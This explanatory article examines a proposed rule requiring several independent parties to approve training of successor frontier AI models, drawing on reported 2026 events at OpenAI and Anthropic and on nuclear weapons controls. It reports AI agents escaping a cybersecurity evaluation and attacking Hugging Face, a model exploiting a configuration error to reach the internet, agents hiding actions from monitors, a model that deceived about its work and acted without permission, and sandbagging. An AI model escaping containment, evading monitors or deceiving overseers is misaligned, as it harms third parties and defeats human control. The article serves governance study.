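# Requiring several independent parties to approve the training of successor AI

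## What joint approval means and who decides today

Joint approval of successor training is a proposed rule for companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time. Under the rule, a company could start training a new frontier model with substantial help from its existing models only after a set number of independent parties had agreed. No government or company appears to apply such a rule today. Each company's leaders decide for themselves when a training run starts, stops and resumes.

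### AI models in the making of AI models

Training is the stage at which a company uses enormous amounts of computation to adjust a model's internal numbers until the model performs well. Developing a model also requires writing code, setting up infrastructure, and coming up with methods worth trying. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* classes the first two as engineering. Successor training means training a new frontier model when existing models do a substantial part of this supporting work.

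The practice is not new, though its extent has changed. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* that for years people have used one generation of models to write code for the systems that produce the next.

Recursive self-improvement is the loop that could follow, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build the next ones. Companies disagree about how much of the loop must run without people for the term to apply. The Los Angeles Times reports that some count any feedback from a model into its successor, while others reserve the term for AI that does the whole job autonomously. A rule based on the loose definition would have applied for years already, while one based on the strict definition would apply to nothing yet. Dario Amodei, the chief executive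 of Anthropic, said on November 30, 2026 that models cannot build their successors without human intervention and understanding, though he added that they could become capable of it "in the near future", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, a project to work out oversight for such systems, notes that there is also no consensus on which signals should trigger closer monitoring or a pause. The term "successor training" avoids only part of this problem, because "substantial" is also a matter of degree.

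By Anthropic's own measure, its model Claude led 26% of the company's model research and development in August 2026. "Led" means that Claude can complete most of a given task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt", with people still supervising. Anthropic also reports that Claude writes 80% of the company's code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* adds that human review of that code has become the slow step. A company in a hurry would therefore have a reason to reduce that review.

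Both figures come from Anthropic. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, provided a partial outside check on November 5, when it published the results of an 11-week review inside the company. Its staff interviewed employees and saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's central estimate is that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of benchmark scores, growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval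 1.5 to 2.8).

METR attributes around 80% of this speed-up to the use of AI, again with much uncertainty, and is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain it. The 80% is AI's share of the acceleration, not its share of the research. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI advances their work mainly as an assistant rather than through fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw signs that autonomous contributions will soon play a larger part.

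The doubling deserves some weight, but readers outside the company cannot check it. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential material and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, saying that an explanation of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. McCandlish also said that AI is speeding up the research "but it's hard to say exactly how much". METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement. It adds that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make growth in any later period look faster by comparison. METR gave almost no weight to informal polls in which employees estimated that they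 were up to 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, because one person's faster work does not make the whole company that much faster.

### Companies decide alone

OpenAI gave the clearest examples of how such decisions get made when it stopped and restarted its own training twice within three months. In July 2026, its agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful attempts) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was also holding back its largest planned run while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones.

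According to the same post, OpenAI's monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This is a fairly strict check, but all of these teams work for OpenAI, which said it intended to bring in external organisations later.

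The next pause came in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models and set teams of AI agents to try to escape from its restricted environments. Some succeeded by finding previously unknown software flaws that let them move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI patched these flaws, then resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on October 1, ending an 11-day pause, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports.

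OpenAI announced the restart on October 23, three weeks after training had resumed. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had described weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The fixes may have been adequate, but the company with the most to gain from restarting was also the one that judged whether restarting was safe.

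Anthropic has also acted on its own authority. It moved the start of its next model's pre-training from November to January and adopted a 14-day waiting period before a new frontier model may help develop later ones. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports these steps alongside OpenAI's proposals of the same day. Outsiders can give their opinion, but Anthropic decides whether it has crossed a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rulebook for handling growing risks. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who compared METR's findings with the policy and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration." McCandlish, replying to the METR report, promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stands.

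The United States government has mostly left these decisions to AI companies. NDTV reports in *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* that President Donald Trump's administration has encouraged the companies to police themselves on safety.

### Two worries

The case for joint approval rests on two fears, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, expressed versions of both in a post on September 14, 2026. He warned that people could lose control of the future to AI and that power could concentrate in one person or company, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*.

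One concern is the concentration of power, because whoever controls the training of the next model has a say in what it will do and for whom. A chief executive, or a government pressuring one, could steer it towards private ends. Writers on AI-enabled coups have examined this possibility at length. If existing models do most of the training work, such a leader needs fewer human colleagues, so fewer people could refuse.

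A company could lose control of an AI system without bad intentions, simply by moving too fast. The Los Angeles Times reports that OpenAI has acknowledged it has not yet worked out a safe way to reach full recursive self-improvement with systems that are still "aligned", meaning that they behave as people intend. OpenAI has also described its September pause as a real competitive disadvantage, which it accepted without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Anthropic has said that it would slow or pause its development if its global competitors verifiably did the same. Each company thus has a reason to keep going while the others do, and one of them could start a training run that it later finds it cannot control.

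A joint approval rule addresses both worries, but the approvers need different qualities for each. They can restrain an ambitious leader only if the leader cannot command them. To restrain a hurried company, they must understand the technical risk and not be in the same hurry.

### Advice, audits, licences and votes

Under a joint approval rule, an act cannot go ahead until a set number of independent parties have agreed to it. Each party whose agreement counts is an approver. Several existing and proposed arrangements look similar but do not meet one part of this definition.

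Advice is the weakest arrangement related to joint approval, because a company can hear the advice and proceed anyway. Embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access inside an AI company, are so far closer to advisers than to approvers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes their access as employee-like and reports that Anthropic has begun working with them. Good access greatly improves their advice but does not by itself give them the power to refuse approval.

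An audit after the fact comes too late to stop anything. METR's review of Anthropic shows the difference in timing. Anthropic finished training an unreleased model, which METR's report calls Model 4, in September and October, while the review was still under way. METR published its findings in November. It had what it called unprecedented access and reached its own conclusions, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that it had a vote on whether Model 4 should exist. (An audit can still inform the next decision, and approvers would need evidence of just this sort.)

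A regulator's licence comes much closer to joint approval, since it is binding and must be obtained before training. One of Amodei's proposals for legislation would have public agencies or licensed third parties test models, with the power to block their training or deployment, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. With a single licensing agency, this amounts to a joint approval rule with two parties, because the company must want to train and the agency must agree. Having only two parties is a weakness, since a government that controls the agency can use it against a company it dislikes, and a company that wins over the agency faces no other outside check. Joint approval in the fuller sense divides the outside decision among several bodies, so that none of them decides alone.

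OpenAI's proposal of November 30 is further from joint approval. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, want laboratories to agree on shared capability thresholds and to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Diario TI reports that their essay leaves open who would verify compliance and what would follow a breach. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had gone a little further in September. He suggested that today's voluntary frameworks might have to become widely mandated standards, possibly involving third-party auditors, governments or international bodies, as Kumari (2026) reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*. Much the same bodies could serve as approvers, but Pachocki was discussing standards and did not propose giving them votes.

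### The Beijing statement

The idea that AI should need permission to build its successors predates these proposals. On March 10 and 11, 2024, scientists from China and the West met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The prominent computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao were among those who signed the resulting statement, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'*. One of the red lines the signatories proposed rules out AI that replicates or upgrades itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". They specified that this includes creating new AI systems at least as capable as the original, so the red line covers successor training, or at least its fully automated form.

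IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) requires human approval without specifying whose, or how many people must give it. One executive's sign-off on a run would satisfy the wording, and OpenAI's restart on October 1 would have satisfied it too. The statement assigns enforcement mainly to governments, which would register training runs above certain thresholds and make market access depend on compliance. A later text, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, would have developers demonstrate to their domestic authorities that their systems will not cross the red lines, which again means one regulator per country. Chinese officials who met the scientists in Beijing expressed enthusiasm for the red lines, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account on the website of the research organisation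 FAR.AI, but this is weak evidence that any government would submit its own laboratories to such a rule.

### An example with five approvers

Suppose that, to fill the gap the Beijing statement left, a joint approval rule gave one vote each to five approvers: the developer's own safety committee, a national regulator, an independent auditor, a rival laboratory and an international body. Training could start once any three of them agreed. This is a *k*-of-*n* threshold, which requires at least *k* of *n* approvers to agree, with *k* = 3 and *n* = 5. The scheme is hypothetical, and both the choice of approvers and the threshold of three are open to dispute.

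In this simple version, the developer's committee can supply only one vote, so the company always needs at least two outsiders to approve. Blocking a run takes three approvers that refuse or stay silent. The regulator, the auditor and the rival could also approve a run that the developer's own safety committee opposes. Approval would not oblige the company to train anything, but its executives could overrule their committee and cite the three outside approvals in support.

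If this rule had been in force at the end of September 2026 and had covered restarts, OpenAI would have had to show its repairs to the other approvers before October 1. An auditor in the position of METR or Redwood Research could have withheld its vote until it had verified the fixes. OpenAI could still have gone ahead with votes from its own committee and any two of the remaining three, perhaps after 11 days or perhaps many more.

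## How nuclear weapons rules divide authority

Evidence on how a scheme like the five-approver one would behave has to come from other fields. Nuclear weapons are the obvious starting point, because the United States has worked for decades to ensure that no soldier can set one off alone. The nuclear historian Wellerstein (2020) points out that none of the present arrangements are obvious and that many resulted from long debate and experiment.

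In the United States, the president alone decides whether to order the use of a nuclear weapon, but several people must cooperate to carry out the order.

### Two people at the weapon

The two-person rule bars anyone from working on a nuclear weapon alone. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) requires each unit to mark out "no-lone zones", where at least two authorised people must be present for any task. Both must be certified under the Personnel Reliability Program, which screens for mental, physical and personal fitness. They must also have completed safety training, know the task's safety requirements, and be able to spot an incorrect or unauthorised step promptly.

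Units must report a violation whenever a lone person had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if nothing happened. Someone may be alone in a lavatory inside the zone if it offers no access to the weapon. Guards at the entrance cannot pair with the people inside, and two people with only interim certification cannot pair with each other. These details make the rule fairly easy to enforce, because an inspector only has to establish who was where and doesn't have to judge an airman's intentions.

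### Launching a Minuteman missile

Launching a Minuteman, America's land-based intercontinental missile, requires people in more than one place. Crews of two officers sit in underground launch control centres, some miles from the silos. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes the sequence at a Cold War centre that is now a historic site. After an alarm, the officers would hear a coded order over a speaker and check that it was authentic. They would then open a small red safe, take out two keys, read the codes aloud to each other and turn the keys in unison. The switches were 12 feet apart so that one person could not reach both. A launch would still require another "vote", either from a second launch centre or from an airborne command post.

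In today's Minuteman III procedure, a code also enables the missile before anyone turns a key. Wiese's Air Force article *The myth of the big red button* quotes an officer who compares this step to cocking a pistol. The two officers in a launch control centre then operate a key and three other switches together to send one launch vote. The missile needs votes from two crews, and a squadron has five centres, so the threshold is roughly 2 of 5.

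The same design keeps a single crew from blocking a launch. According to Wiese, several centres together can override one that tries to stop an authorised launch. An aircraft can also send the launch signal by radio if an enemy has compromised every crew on the ground.

The computer scientist Steven Bellovin (2025), in *When your security is too secure*, repeats a story that launch officers independently worked out how one person could turn both keys, by fastening a spoon to one key and pulling it with a string. He knows the story only from his reading. If it is true, the 12 feet between the keys would not have stopped one officer from casting a whole centre's vote, but a launch would still have required a vote from another centre, miles away.

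### Always and never

Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, explains the power to override a reluctant crew by what he calls the always/never dilemma. In *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Feaver (2017) told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the weapons must always be available when the president orders their use. If an enemy believed that a surprise attack could paralyse the arsenal, it would have a powerful reason to strike first in a crisis. But the weapons must also never detonate by accident or without authorisation.

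Measures that help with one of these aims can damage the other. If a president gives lower commanders the authority to fire, an enemy can no longer prevent retaliation by destroying Washington. But one of those commanders may fire by mistake in the confusion of battle. Feaver sees no single optimal balance, because the best balance depends on technology and the threats a country faces.

Under any joint approval rule, each extra approver similarly makes a reckless act less likely but a justified act slower or less certain. How much that delay matters differs greatly between missile launches and training runs.

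### Locks with the code held elsewhere

Two-person rules work only where trustworthy people have physical control of the weapon. By about 1960 the United States had placed weapons with NATO allies on terms that made such control doubtful. At one allied base, American inspectors found an aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons, with a foreign pilot in the cockpit and one 18-year-old American sentry with a carbine to maintain American control. The sentry told them he would shoot the pilot if the pilot tried to take off without permission, and Harold Agnew, a physicist on the visit, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

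A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock built into a nuclear weapon that stops anyone from arming it without a code held elsewhere. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, reports that President John F. Kennedy and his national security adviser halted the dispersal of weapons to European allies until there were plans to install PALs. In *National Security Action Memorandum No 160*, dated June 6, 1962, Kennedy committed the government to buying PALs for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including weapons assigned to American forces.

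A memo attached to the directive, by Kennedy's science adviser Jerome Wiesner, lists four possible aims for the lock, in order of difficulty:

1. stopping a single psychotic individual;
2. meeting the legal and political requirements of American control;
3. preventing unauthorised use by American or allied troops during high tension or combat;
4. making a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that had seized it by force.

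Wiesner thought existing safeguards at least partly met the first aim. The available hardware could not fully achieve the last aim, which would require a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock.

Some of the first locks were electromechanical switches that had to receive a preset number before the weapon would work. Others were combination locks covering the socket for an arming plug. Engineers later put the lock deep inside the weapon, where it appears to interrupt the circuits needed for arming, though the details remain secret. Codes grew from three or four digits to six and then twelve. One four-digit version let two people each know half the combination. With the more advanced models, too many wrong entries or an attempt to bypass the lock will permanently disable the weapon, which must then go back to the factory. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon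 System Safety Program Manual* (2014) nevertheless describes PALs only as devices that "delay" a deliberate unauthorised detonation.

How much control a PAL gives depends on who has the code. Wiesner noted that any level of command could hold it, down to the American officer guarding the weapon in the field, and that releasing it to him would restore the same readiness and control that existed before the lock was installed. The government could therefore install every lock and gain almost no additional control. The president also carries codes, but these prove that an order comes from the president and do not themselves unlock a weapon.

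Installation also took much longer than planned. The Atomic Energy Commission had estimated that a crash programme could finish by August 1964. In 1974, during a dispute between two NATO members, the Secretary of Defense learned that many battlefield weapons still had no PAL. Installing the rest took another two years.

Bellovin (2004) argues in *The secret code is 00000000* that these locks (PALs) were there because allies held some of the weapons and Warsaw Pact troops might overrun others near the West German border, and that they had nothing to do with restraining American launch officers. The Pentagon resisted the locks at first but came to like them because it could place locked weapons further forward despite the risk that they would be overrun.

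### One person gives the order

The president has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons, above all these keys and codes. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) bases this authority on the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. Military advisers may advise the president, but they must then transmit the order and see that it is carried out. An earlier edition of the primer, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, states that the president does not need the agreement of those advisers or of Congress.

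*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) shows that the Secretary of War and the Army chief of staff approved the 1945 order to drop atomic bombs on Japan, and that President Harry Truman did not initiate it. The order allowed commanders to drop further bombs as soon as they were ready. Truman took control of the decision to use atomic bombs that August. In 1948 the National Security Council adopted a policy that left the decision to the president, and the Pentagon reaffirmed this as recently as 2024.

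Sole authority therefore began partly as a restraint on generals. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who became a critic of nuclear policy, gave a similar account of the modern protocol in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*. He dated it to the early 1960s, when officials wanted to keep the decision out of military hands and had to plan for missiles that could arrive within 15 to 30 minutes. Even then, the president's authority was not quite sole. *Understanding Cyber Conflict* recounts how President Dwight Eisenhower's administration authorised some nuclear use in advance, without knowing exactly when or how commanders would act on it.

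Critics have proposed sharing the decision to launch. Feaver mentions proposals to require cabinet officials to certify certain launch orders or the president to consult Congress first, and warns that they raise serious constitutional questions. War on the Rocks' *Donald Trump and Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* rejects multiple authorisation, even if the president's stability is in doubt, because extra safeguards tend to weaken a system that depends on speed. In a poll that Knight-Boyle cites, however, 61% of Americans said they were somewhat or very uncomfortable with the present rule.

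An AI company could copy the two-person rule quite easily. Two engineers would each have to enter credentials before a large training job could start, which would stop a rogue employee, or an AI agent with one stolen password, from launching a run. It would not restrain a chief executive who had ordered the run, because both engineers would be doing their jobs by starting it. A joint approval rule has to divide the decision itself, and the United States government chose not to divide the decision to use nuclear weapons.

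The main reason for that choice does not apply to training, since no one has to decide on a training run within minutes. OpenAI's September pause and Anthropic's postponed training run may have been costly, but both companies survived. The other historical reason, keeping the decision with an elected civilian, does not apply to a chief executive, who is not elected.

### Two governments and a submarine

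Britain came closer to full joint approval. Between 1959 and 1963 it hosted 60 American Thor missiles, which the Royal Air Force operated. Britain and the United States had agreed in 1958 that launching them would be "a matter for joint decision by the two Governments". A British officer's key started the launch sequence, and an American officer's key armed the warhead. This was a 2-of-2 threshold with a mandatory seat for each government, so neither could launch an armed missile without the other's agreement.

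The published agreement is fairly clear about the rule, but nobody knows how well the keys would have enforced it in a war. A handful of American officers guarded their half of the arrangement on British-run bases. The United States did not rely on shared control everywhere. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, on Kennedy's orders, told the American commander in Turkey to destroy the Jupiter missiles there rather than let anyone launch them without Kennedy's explicit permission.

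NATO still uses a form of dual control. Under the Department of Defense manual, American custodians hand a weapon to an allied unit only after valid orders have reached them through two channels. The manual allows many safety rules to be set aside in an emergency, but not this one.

The most famous story of a second person preventing nuclear war comes from a Soviet submarine. On October 27, 1962, American ships near Cuba dropped small explosive charges to force B-59 to surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo and had lost contact with Moscow. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer aboard, recalled decades later that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, lost his temper and ordered the crew to ready the torpedo. In the popular version, three officers had to agree before the submarine could fire, and Vasili Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, refused.

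Orlov described the captain mastering his anger, consulting Arkhipov and the political officer, and then deciding to surface. Other Soviet submariners have questioned parts of his account, and recollections differ on what orders the captains had received before they sailed. The episode is decent evidence that a calm colleague of equal rank can help in a crisis, but poor evidence for a formal three-vote rule, which may never have existed.

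### When the safeguards failed

One officer Wiese interviewed says that the Minuteman system has no single points of failure. The Department of Defense manual is more cautious, stating that its safeguards "do not provide absolute assurance" and that layering them reduces the potential for such points. The historical record supports the manual's caution. Feaver ranks the weaknesses in nuclear command, where he says "hardware is trumped by software, and software is trumped by wetware". By software he means rules and procedures, such as those for distributing codes, and by wetware, people.

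The best-known alleged failure is a software failure in this sense. Blair wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command, which then ran the missiles, had set the Minuteman launch codes to eight zeros and left them that way until 1977. The Air Force denied in 2014 ever using such a code. In a 2004 post, Bellovin faulted Blair for confusing PALs, which sit inside the warhead, with the separate controls on launching the missile. A memo listed as the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) is consistent with this correction, because it shows that officials had put off deciding whether to apply PALs to the missile at all.

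Bellovin did not find the zeros themselves surprising, however, because the Pentagon greatly feared that a malfunction would prevent a launch. In his 2025 post, he also writes that senior generals disliked Kennedy and took his order for locks as a sign that he distrusted them. But Bellovin works from documents and other people's accounts, so his agreement adds little independent support to the claim, which still rests largely on Blair's word. If Blair was right, the launch crews already knew the code they were supposed to receive from their superiors, and only the keys and the second crew's vote prevented them from launching without authorization.

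On August 29, 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded 12 cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber without realizing that six carried nuclear warheads. The bomber stood on the tarmac overnight without the guard that nuclear weapons require, then flew to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, where hours passed before anyone noticed the warheads. In all, the Air Force lost track of them for about 36 hours.

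The crews who took the missiles out of storage, moved them and loaded them should each have checked what they carried, and the aircrew should have checked too. The aircrew's navigator inspected only the missiles under one wing, which were the harmless ones. More than one person was present at almost every stage, and each group seems to have assumed that an earlier one had looked. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that adding backups can encourage this kind of neglect.

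In January 2014 the Air Force disclosed that launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing answers to a monthly proficiency test, some of them by text message. By the end of the month it had suspended 92 people, about half of the base's missile crews, for cheating or for knowing about it and not reporting it. Deborah Lee James, the Secretary of the Air Force, said the officers had cheated to get perfect scores rather than to pass, because their commanders used the scores in deciding promotions.

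The two-person rule assumes that one officer will report another's misconduct, and dozens of these officers had not done so, although nothing suggests that they would have launched a missile without orders. This is a common-cause failure, in which one influence (here the pressure for perfect scores) makes several supposedly independent people fail together. Auditors and safety committees that depend on the same laboratory for work could fail in the same way.

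As far as the public knows, no one has ever detonated a nuclear weapon without authorization. This record is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that any particular safeguard works, because several operate at once and few people have probably tried to defeat them. Feaver refers to "far too many close calls".

### What carries over to training

Approvers need to understand the work, as the second person must under the nuclear rules. An approver with a vote but no technical staff would be like an airman who could not recognise a wrong step. The Minuteman votes also show why it helps to put approvers in different places under different superiors, since the same trick or pressure is then less likely to reach them all.

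PALs are relevant because a company holds its own models and computers, much as allied pilots sat in aircraft loaded with American bombs. An outside approver's refusal would bind the company only if the approver controlled something the company needed. Chip licences, which would make AI chips depend on outside permission to run, are a proposed counterpart to the PAL.

Feaver also describes a "paradox of control" that would probably also arise in AI laboratories. The more tightly senior commanders restrict their subordinates, the more reason the subordinates have to find workarounds that their superiors do not know about or fully understand. Engineers who faced a slow vote could divide one training run into several smaller ones, or present a new model as an update to an old one. They would have more reason to do so than missile crews, because a missile deters attacks without being launched,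 while a company earns nothing from a model it has not trained.

Physical custody is the weakest part of the comparison. A warhead is in one place, and its lock travels with it. A trained model is a file that someone can copy, and locking one data centre would not stop a copy in another from helping to build a successor. Guards can count warheads, but approvers would have no comparable way to know they had found every copy.

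The launch crew's work takes less than five minutes, according to the National Park Service, and nobody can recall the missile afterwards. A large training run, by contrast, takes weeks or months, so approvers could still stop it if they learned something alarming halfway through. But training has no single moment equivalent to turning the keys. A company tests methods on small models, starts the main run, restarts it after faults and later adds reinforcement learning, and its existing models may help with each step.

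## What exactly the parties approve

A joint approval rule has to specify which step in AI development needs a vote, and that step is hard to identify. If the approvers vote only on the main training run, a laboratory can add much of a model's ability before or after it without their approval. Requiring a vote on everything that improves a model would cover most of the laboratory's daily work.

### How models gain ability

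Pretraining is the first stage, when a model learns to predict text and other data from a huge collection. It is the easiest stage to recognise because it usually uses a large cluster of chips for weeks or months. The company then applies reinforcement learning, which can turn one pretrained model into several quite different ones.

OpenAI's unreleased GPT-6.1 Astra shows why the later stages matter. OpenAI cancelled the release in September 2026 because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and would push ahead on tasks without asking permission. But the company hopes to reuse the same pretrained base model for further reinforcement learning, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. A rule requiring a vote only on pretraining would not cover those later runs.

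Distillation is another way to avoid a vote that is required only for large training runs. A company trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model. The student can need far less computation than the teacher did, because much of the computationally intensive learning has already happened.

Small experiments are harder still to regulate. Researchers, or AI agents working for them, try many changes on small models and apply the best ones to large models. If one change to the training algorithm gives the same result with 30% less computation, a company permitted to use 2 × 10²⁶ operations can do what used to take about 2.9 × 10²⁶. None of the experiments would have looked like the training of a frontier model, but together they would make the next permitted run stronger. METR's review of Anthropic suggests this is a practical concern, since faster growth in computing power did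 not explain the company's acceleration.

Amodei accepts that there is no natural boundary. He calls recursive self-improvement "a broad spectrum of activities" in a passage quoted by Häggström (2026) in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. At one end, models have for years sped up the calculations on a company's chips and written code for filtering data. At the other, a future model would build its successor without human involvement. Successor training covers a range of activities between these ends, so a rule needs to specify when a company must seek approval.

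### Four possible triggers

Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in a run, is the trigger for approval that outsiders can check most easily. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed an international authority over any project above a threshold of capability or resources such as compute, with no licences or audits for smaller projects. It argued that tracking compute and energy use could make this workable.

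A company can also work out the figure before it starts. For pretraining, a common approximation is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable internal numbers) that are active for each piece of text and *D* is the number of tokens, the word fragments that the model reads. A model with one trillion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens would need about 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations.

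However, the amount of compute used to train a model is only loosely related to what the model can do. A company could also split one run into two, each below the limit. Counting the compute used to train a model and all its ancestors, including any teacher models, would account for split runs and most distillation. It would not account for better algorithms or distinguish a run designed by people from one designed by AI.

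A model's measured capabilities indicate its danger more directly. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) made AI self-improvement one of three areas in which the company tracks its models' abilities. A model that reached the "High" level would need sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reached "Critical" would also need them during development.

But nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The approvers could test its predecessor and extrapolate, or test checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) and halt the run if a score passed the threshold. Either way, the score might understate the model's abilities. The same framework lists "sandbagging", in which a model intentionally underperforms, among the risks that OpenAI was still learning to evaluate.

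The share of work led by AI fits the definition of successor training best, but the figure depends heavily on who measures it and how. Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code and leads 26% of its model research and development, so a 50% threshold would be met by the first measure but not the second. Anthropic also reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025, but this measures output, not the share of work led by AI. A company could stay under the limit by having an employee click "accept" on each change that an AI wrote.

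The remaining option is to let a company finish training a new model but require it to get permission before using the model in research on later ones. The company can enforce this with ordinary access controls, and the restriction applies at the point where each generation would start to speed up the next. It doesn't cover older models, which could keep building the successor in the meantime.

Compute and use thresholds are probably the best triggers for requiring approval, because a company would find it hard to dispute whether it had crossed them. Capability is better suited to deciding how much evidence the approvers should demand. AI's share of the work is too easy to adjust to serve as a legal boundary, though the approvers would still want to know it.

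### Amodei's waiting period

Three texts from late 2026 come closest to setting out what a company should have to show before it trains or uses a new model. None proposes a joint approval rule, but each contains something such a rule would need.

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. His November 30 essay outlines legislation to bring this about, based on five principles. Companies would assess their risks, undergo outside tests and audits, and host embedded evaluators, while the law would limit the speed of self-improvement and pace the frontier as a whole.

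Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the risk assessments would apply when a company starts training a new frontier model, starts using one internally, or releases one. The authorities could block a model, including its use inside the company, if its risk to society was unacceptable. Under the principle of pacing the frontier, regulators could stop the training or deployment of a model above certain capability thresholds if it lacked matching safeguards, as La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* also reports.

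The speed limit is a legal waiting period that would give people time to study a new model before it is used in the research. Amodei suggests "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" for any frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, and would let a qualified agency extend the period substantially.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment, a 14-day wait that starts when training ends and rules out only research aimed at making future models more capable. Mynavi News reports that the model may still work on security and safety during that time, once Anthropic has confirmed that it is safe to use internally. The company may lengthen the wait later, according to The Straits Times.

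The exemption makes sense, since safety researchers need good tools too. But it will be awkward to apply, because a model that finds errors in training code makes the training safer and may also make it more efficient. The starting date is also imprecise, because a checkpoint can do useful work before training has finished, and Anthropic's wording doesn't obviously prevent that.

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, found the 14 days so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. He supposes that after six more generations of Claude, Anthropic could no longer stop its AI, and calculates that the rule would delay that point by 6 × 14 = 84 days. On the same assumption, Amodei's proposed law would delay it by 360 to 540 days. Both totals are generous, because they assume no progress happens while the new model waits.

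Häggström wants Anthropic to stop altogether, so no waiting period would satisfy him. His multiplication also leaves out how a wait would limit much faster development. Suppose each model must help build the next and training takes no time. A 14-day wait would still limit the company to about 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait to six and a 90-day wait to four. When models take months to develop, the rule would slow the company only slightly, but it would slow a runaway loop much more. At 26 generations a year, though, people would have very little time to understand each model.

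Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic continued small-scale research and development, so it could still discover better methods.

Some critics online accused the company of missing a deadline and calling it restraint. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan Freedom Bunker piece hostile to the plan, reports that Anthropic's stock market prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in late October and attributed it to protection against theft. This is some evidence against the idea that Anthropic invented the explanation for the essay, though the company may still have had mixed motives. The piece also reports that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer signs off a risk assessment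 before each more powerful training run. If so, the company already has a signed document for the decision, but its own employee signs it.

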